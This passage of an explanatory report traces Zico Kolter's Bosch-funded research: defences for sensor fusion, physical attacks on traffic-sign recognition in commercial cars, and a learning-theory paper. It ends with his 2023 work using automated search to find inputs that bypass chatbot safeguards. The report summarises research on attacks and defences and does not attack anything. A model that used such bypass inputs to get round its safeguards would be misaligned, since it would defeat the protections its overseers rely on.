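| Odd-one-out defence | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked input left out | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

One attacked input can override two good ones because these models combine numerical values, and a large value can outweigh the others. If the good inputs each contribute +2 in favour of a car and the attacked input contributes −10, the total is −6 and the model misses the car. A model that averaged the three inputs' outputs did no better than the standard one.

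The *odd-one-out* defence adds a small network that compares the inputs. It gives one probability that each input is the corrupted one and another that all of them are fine. With three inputs there are four ways to combine them, one that uses everything and three that each leave out one input. The model calculates all four and weights them by the probabilities:

output = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

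Here e₁ is the combination that leaves out the first input, and o₁ is the probability that the first input is corrupted. The second and third terms follow the same pattern, and e₄ combines all three inputs. If the small network assigns a 95% probability to the colour picture being corrupted, 95% of the weight goes to the combination that ignores it. On KITTI, the small network was correct in 93% to 98% of cases. Only about 3% of the model's weights needed robust training, since the parts that process each input separately were left unchanged.

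The method works best when the inputs carry overlapping information. In cooking videos, the picture, motion and sound carry quite different information, and the small network was right only 67% to 89% of the time. An attack on one input reduced the standard model's accuracy at naming the action from 30% to zero. With the defence, accuracy under attack was 17% to 22%.

This is an empirical defence, but Yang and colleagues tested it against attackers with full knowledge of it, which is a much more serious test than a generic attack. The defence slightly reduced performance on KITTI, where the score for cars fell from 93.5 to 90.6, despite the claim in the abstract that there would be no loss on clean data.

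A more practical problem is that the defence assumes only one corrupted input. In the KITTI test, the colour picture and the stereo depth map both came from cameras, so dirt on one lens could spoil both. Yang and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by altering each input separately in software. They left physical attacks, and attacks on several inputs at once, to later research. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, includes a simulated attack on two kinds of sensor together.

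Many systems also have fewer than three kinds of sensor. With two, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to ignore. Researchers are still testing such systems. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar for five models.

### Attacks on real cars

None of Kolter's studies with Bosch tested an attack on a complete car. Other researchers have tested such attacks, mostly with altered or fake road signs, and their results vary widely. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

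The attacks were much less successful in a broader test. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at a security conference in 2025, tested whether published methods could hide signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations, 28 failed. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported on research models.

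Part of the reason may be that some cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attack on such a car has to hide the sign in every frame until the car has passed. The researchers drove at only 5 miles per hour, which gave the cars many chances to detect the sign.

Memory does not protect a car against fake signs in the same way, because the attack works if the car accepts the sign just once. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), fake signs fooled two production vehicles in 97% of runs, making them display a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing. The low success rate of attacks that hide signs is therefore no reason to think that commercial cars resist physical attacks in general.

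A successful attack on one component may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the driving system as a whole. It also cites another in which patches on the road made an automated steering system steer out of the lane before a driver could react.

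None of these tests involved a marked lens or an attack on combined sensors, so they provide little evidence of how well Li's or Yang's attacks would work in a commercial car. A sticker that works in half the frames might fail against a system that retains its results from the other half. But the sticker travels with the car, so an attack that fails at one sign could still succeed at the next.

### Use in Bosch products

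None of the four studies reports that Bosch used its method in a product. The fuel sensor work came closest, since Wong and colleagues kept the network small enough for an engine controller and worked with measured noise levels. But their results come from recorded data, and they didn't describe a trial in a running engine.

Carmakers already use a neural-network virtual sensor for engine torque from Dumarey, a different supplier, in their vehicles, according to the company's *Virtual sensor using Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But a carmaker that accepts a neural sensor doesn't necessarily ask for a certificate with it.

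## How did the Bosch post fit Kolter's academic research?

Bosch turned Kolter towards its own problems to some extent, as the studies of fuel sensors and camera lenses suggest, but his main line of research had begun before the company hired him.

### The order of events

Wong and Kolter developed their provable defence in 2017 and gave only CMU as their affiliation. A Young Faculty Award from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds US military research, supported the work. The first version of the joint paper by Wong and colleagues, which extended the method to larger networks, appeared on 31 May 2018, four weeks before Bosch announced the appointment. Kolter still gave only CMU as his affiliation in that version and added BCAI later.

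The joint paper also followed a plan that Wong and Kolter had set out. In the conference version of their first paper, they named two directions for further work. One was to handle larger networks, possibly with random projections, as the joint paper did. The other was to handle attacks that don't fit a simple limit on the size of the change. That version came out in 2018, when the work with Bosch may already have begun, so it doesn't prove that the idea of random projections came from CMU. Metzen had also worked in the field. He and three colleagues had published a method for detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and both papers cited it.

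The fuel injection study owes more to Bosch than the other later studies do. Wong and Kolter had tested their method on public datasets of handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and smartphone recordings of people's movements. They would probably not have chosen a fuel injector next without an engine supplier involved.

The other studies are harder to attribute. The camera stickers were relevant to a company that makes driving cameras, but they also belonged to the second direction Wong and Kolter had named. The controllers fitted another of Kolter's existing interests, building optimisation problems into neural networks, because their safety layer solves a small optimisation problem. In the L4DC biography, he acknowledged his funding from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, but the only applications he singled out were smart energy and sustainability, and he did not mention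 cars or factories.

### Who paid and who did the work

Kolter didn't say what share of his group's funding came from BCAI. BCAI's grants supported work on quite different subjects: Jeremy Cohen's on randomized smoothing, Huan Zhang's on verification and, as described below, a student's on the theory of learning.

The sensor-fusion study shows how mixed the arrangements could be. Karren Yang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Manash Barman of CMU worked on it as interns at BCAI, according to Yang and colleagues. Two of their co-authors worked at BCAI, and Kolter listed both BCAI and CMU as affiliations. Although the interns were working in a German company's lab, the study's sponsor was DARPA, the US defence research agency.

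Kolter's double affiliation on such papers meant that both institutions could count the results as their own, but it doesn't show which employer's time or money went into the work.

### A theory paper with Bosch funding

The clearest evidence that Bosch's money also paid for general research is a paper unconnected to any product. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) examined why neural networks work on data they were not trained on. Vaishnavh Nagarajan was a CMU student with a BCAI grant. This research, too, began before the appointment, with a 2017 workshop paper by Nagarajan and Kolter.

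When a model does well on its training examples, its developers want to know how much worse it will do on new ones. *Uniform convergence* is a standard way to put a limit on that gap. Nobody knows beforehand which model training will produce, so the limit has to hold simultaneously for every model it might produce. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that this requirement was too strict for large networks. They trained networks on different amounts of MNIST data and calculated two published limits of this kind. At the rates they measured, ten times as much data would cut the actual error by nearly two-thirds but make the limits almost five times as large.

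They then proved that in some cases no limit of this kind can work. Their simplest case is a model whose input contains a reliable signal and many random numbers. In training, the model learns the signal but also memorises the random numbers in its training examples. On one of those examples, the signal adds 4 to the score for the right answer and the memorised numbers add about 32, for a total of about 36. A new example has different random numbers, which add almost nothing, so the score is about 4 and the answer is still right.

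Now suppose someone reverses the sign of every random number in the training examples. The score becomes 4 − 32, or −28, and the model gets all of them wrong. These reversed examples were just as likely to turn up as the originals, so a limit that covers all likely data and all the resulting models must also cover this combination. It must then allow for a gap of nearly 100%, which makes it useless even though the model rarely fails on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an experiment with a network of 100,000 ReLUs.

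The result has caveats, some of which the two authors stated themselves. Uniform convergence may still work if training includes an explicit penalty on large weights, and the published limits on error behaved better when the networks trained on larger batches. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published, one reviewer wrote that the claim in the title was original but probably incorrect. Another called the example "a bit of a 'straw man'" because it left out such penalties, but raised the paper's score after the authors pointed out that people often train successful networks without them. A third complained that the paper offered no replacement for uniform convergence. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the result a devastating blow to this branch of theory and says there is still no replacement.

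Nagarajan and Kolter won the Outstanding New Directions Paper award in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Bosch announced the prize in a press release that identified Kolter by his company title. Its press photo had the heading "Bosch AI researcher receives important award", and the caption placed Nagarajan at CMU and Kolter at BCAI, though the paper gives both affiliations for Kolter. Bosch had paid for some of the work and was entitled to mention it. But the paper was at least as much the work of two people at the same university, and a reader of the caption would take it for a collaboration between a university researcher and a company one.

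### What company money could offer and distort

Bosch could offer a university group several years of steady funding, places for interns and problems that came with real measurements. The fuel study needed as many measurements as possible because its guarantee depends on how accurately it estimates the sensors' noise. An academic group would have had trouble getting such data on its own.

Bosch's funding seems to have steered Kolter's research towards the company's problems only modestly, given the theory paper and the research that predated the post. Bosch also seems to have allowed a good deal of openness, even about results it might not have welcomed. Kolter's group published an attack on cameras, which Bosch sells, reported that robust training made the fuel sensor less accurate in ordinary use, and released the code for its 2018 method. This is weak evidence, however, because a study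 that Bosch had blocked would leave no public trace. It is unclear whether the contract gave Bosch any say over publication.

The terms Carnegie Mellon University announced gave Kolter influence over how Bosch's money was spent at the university while he also worked for Bosch. A professor in that position might favour projects the sponsor likes without being asked. None of the papers shows that this happened, but a subtle preference would be very hard to detect from them.

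### From pixels to text

In 2023 Kolter and his colleagues showed that an automated search could find inputs that bypassed chatbots' safeguards. "There is no obvious solution," he told the New York Times, in a remark CMU's experts page reproduces from ZDNET. His group had already spent years looking for inputs that make models fail. That earlier research also involved proving that no such input exists, which the 2023 work did not do.

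The certificates for pictures relied on an ε too small to change what a picture shows. Text has no equivalent number, because adding "not" to a sentence changes one word but reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. Yang and colleagues had already run into this difficulty in a test on judging people's sentiment from video, sound and text. They let the attack shift each video value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 256, but the text needed a different kind of rule, so they let the attack replace one word per sentence.

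Even a rule like that is of little use for a chatbot, because an attacker writes the whole message and doesn't have to stay close to any original. A defence that had to cover only 20 added words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have to handle about 10⁹⁴ combinations. Bounding them all at once, as the image methods do, would probably produce bounds that are far too loose, because a range wide enough to enclose thousands of different words would also enclose a vast number of inputs that correspond to no words.

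The output is also a problem, because a chatbot can word a harmful answer in countless ways, whereas a road sign has only one right answer. Researchers would first have to define "harmful" precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. Language models are also much larger than the image networks that verifiers already struggle with.

Kolter still held the Bosch post when he turned to the security of language models. In 2023 he spoke about attacks on these models at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and his speaker biography named him as chief scientist at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. An older biography on his own website gives the same title and lists the security of language models among his subjects. These biographies show that Bosch employed him, but not that it funded this research. He also had support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic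 funder, which included him in its programme on trustworthy AI with a biography that still mentioned Bosch.

By 2024 the change was nearly complete. The five articles on Kolter's expert profile are all about large models or the data for training them, and none is about engines or cameras. In one, he and his colleagues used adversarial search to measure memorisation, counting a passage as memorised if a prompt shorter than the passage could make the model reproduce it. In another, they wrote 200 profiles of invented authors to test whether a model can be made to forget what it has learned. Bosch's later job adverts in Pittsburgh also centred on large models, but so did most AI research by then, so there is little reason to think that Kolter's research led Bosch to this focus or the reverse.

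### Kolter's own account

Kolter's biographies include the change of subject but no explanation for it. On his staff page at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, he described his research as being about how to build systems "that we can truly trust and rely on in complex and novel environments". That description covers both a driving camera and a chatbot, and he may well have seen the two as parts of one project.

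An interview that Bosch released in March 2024 would have been a natural place to discuss this, or how he combined the two jobs, but it was partly an advertisement. An AI system asked the questions. According to the summary on the same profile, the topics include his views on AI in Europe and the United States, the celebrities he would like to meet and his favourite Bosch product.

He was more direct in August 2024, when he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. He told Bloomberg that part of his value was "being deeply involved and integrated in research", including academic research. He was talking about OpenAI, but Bosch would have the same reason to want a chief scientist who kept his university job.

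Kolter now chairs the OpenAI committee. It has the final say on releasing new models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later board appointment. The biography for his 2025 conference talk *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* lists roles outside the university at OpenAI and Gray Swan, and no longer mentions Bosch.
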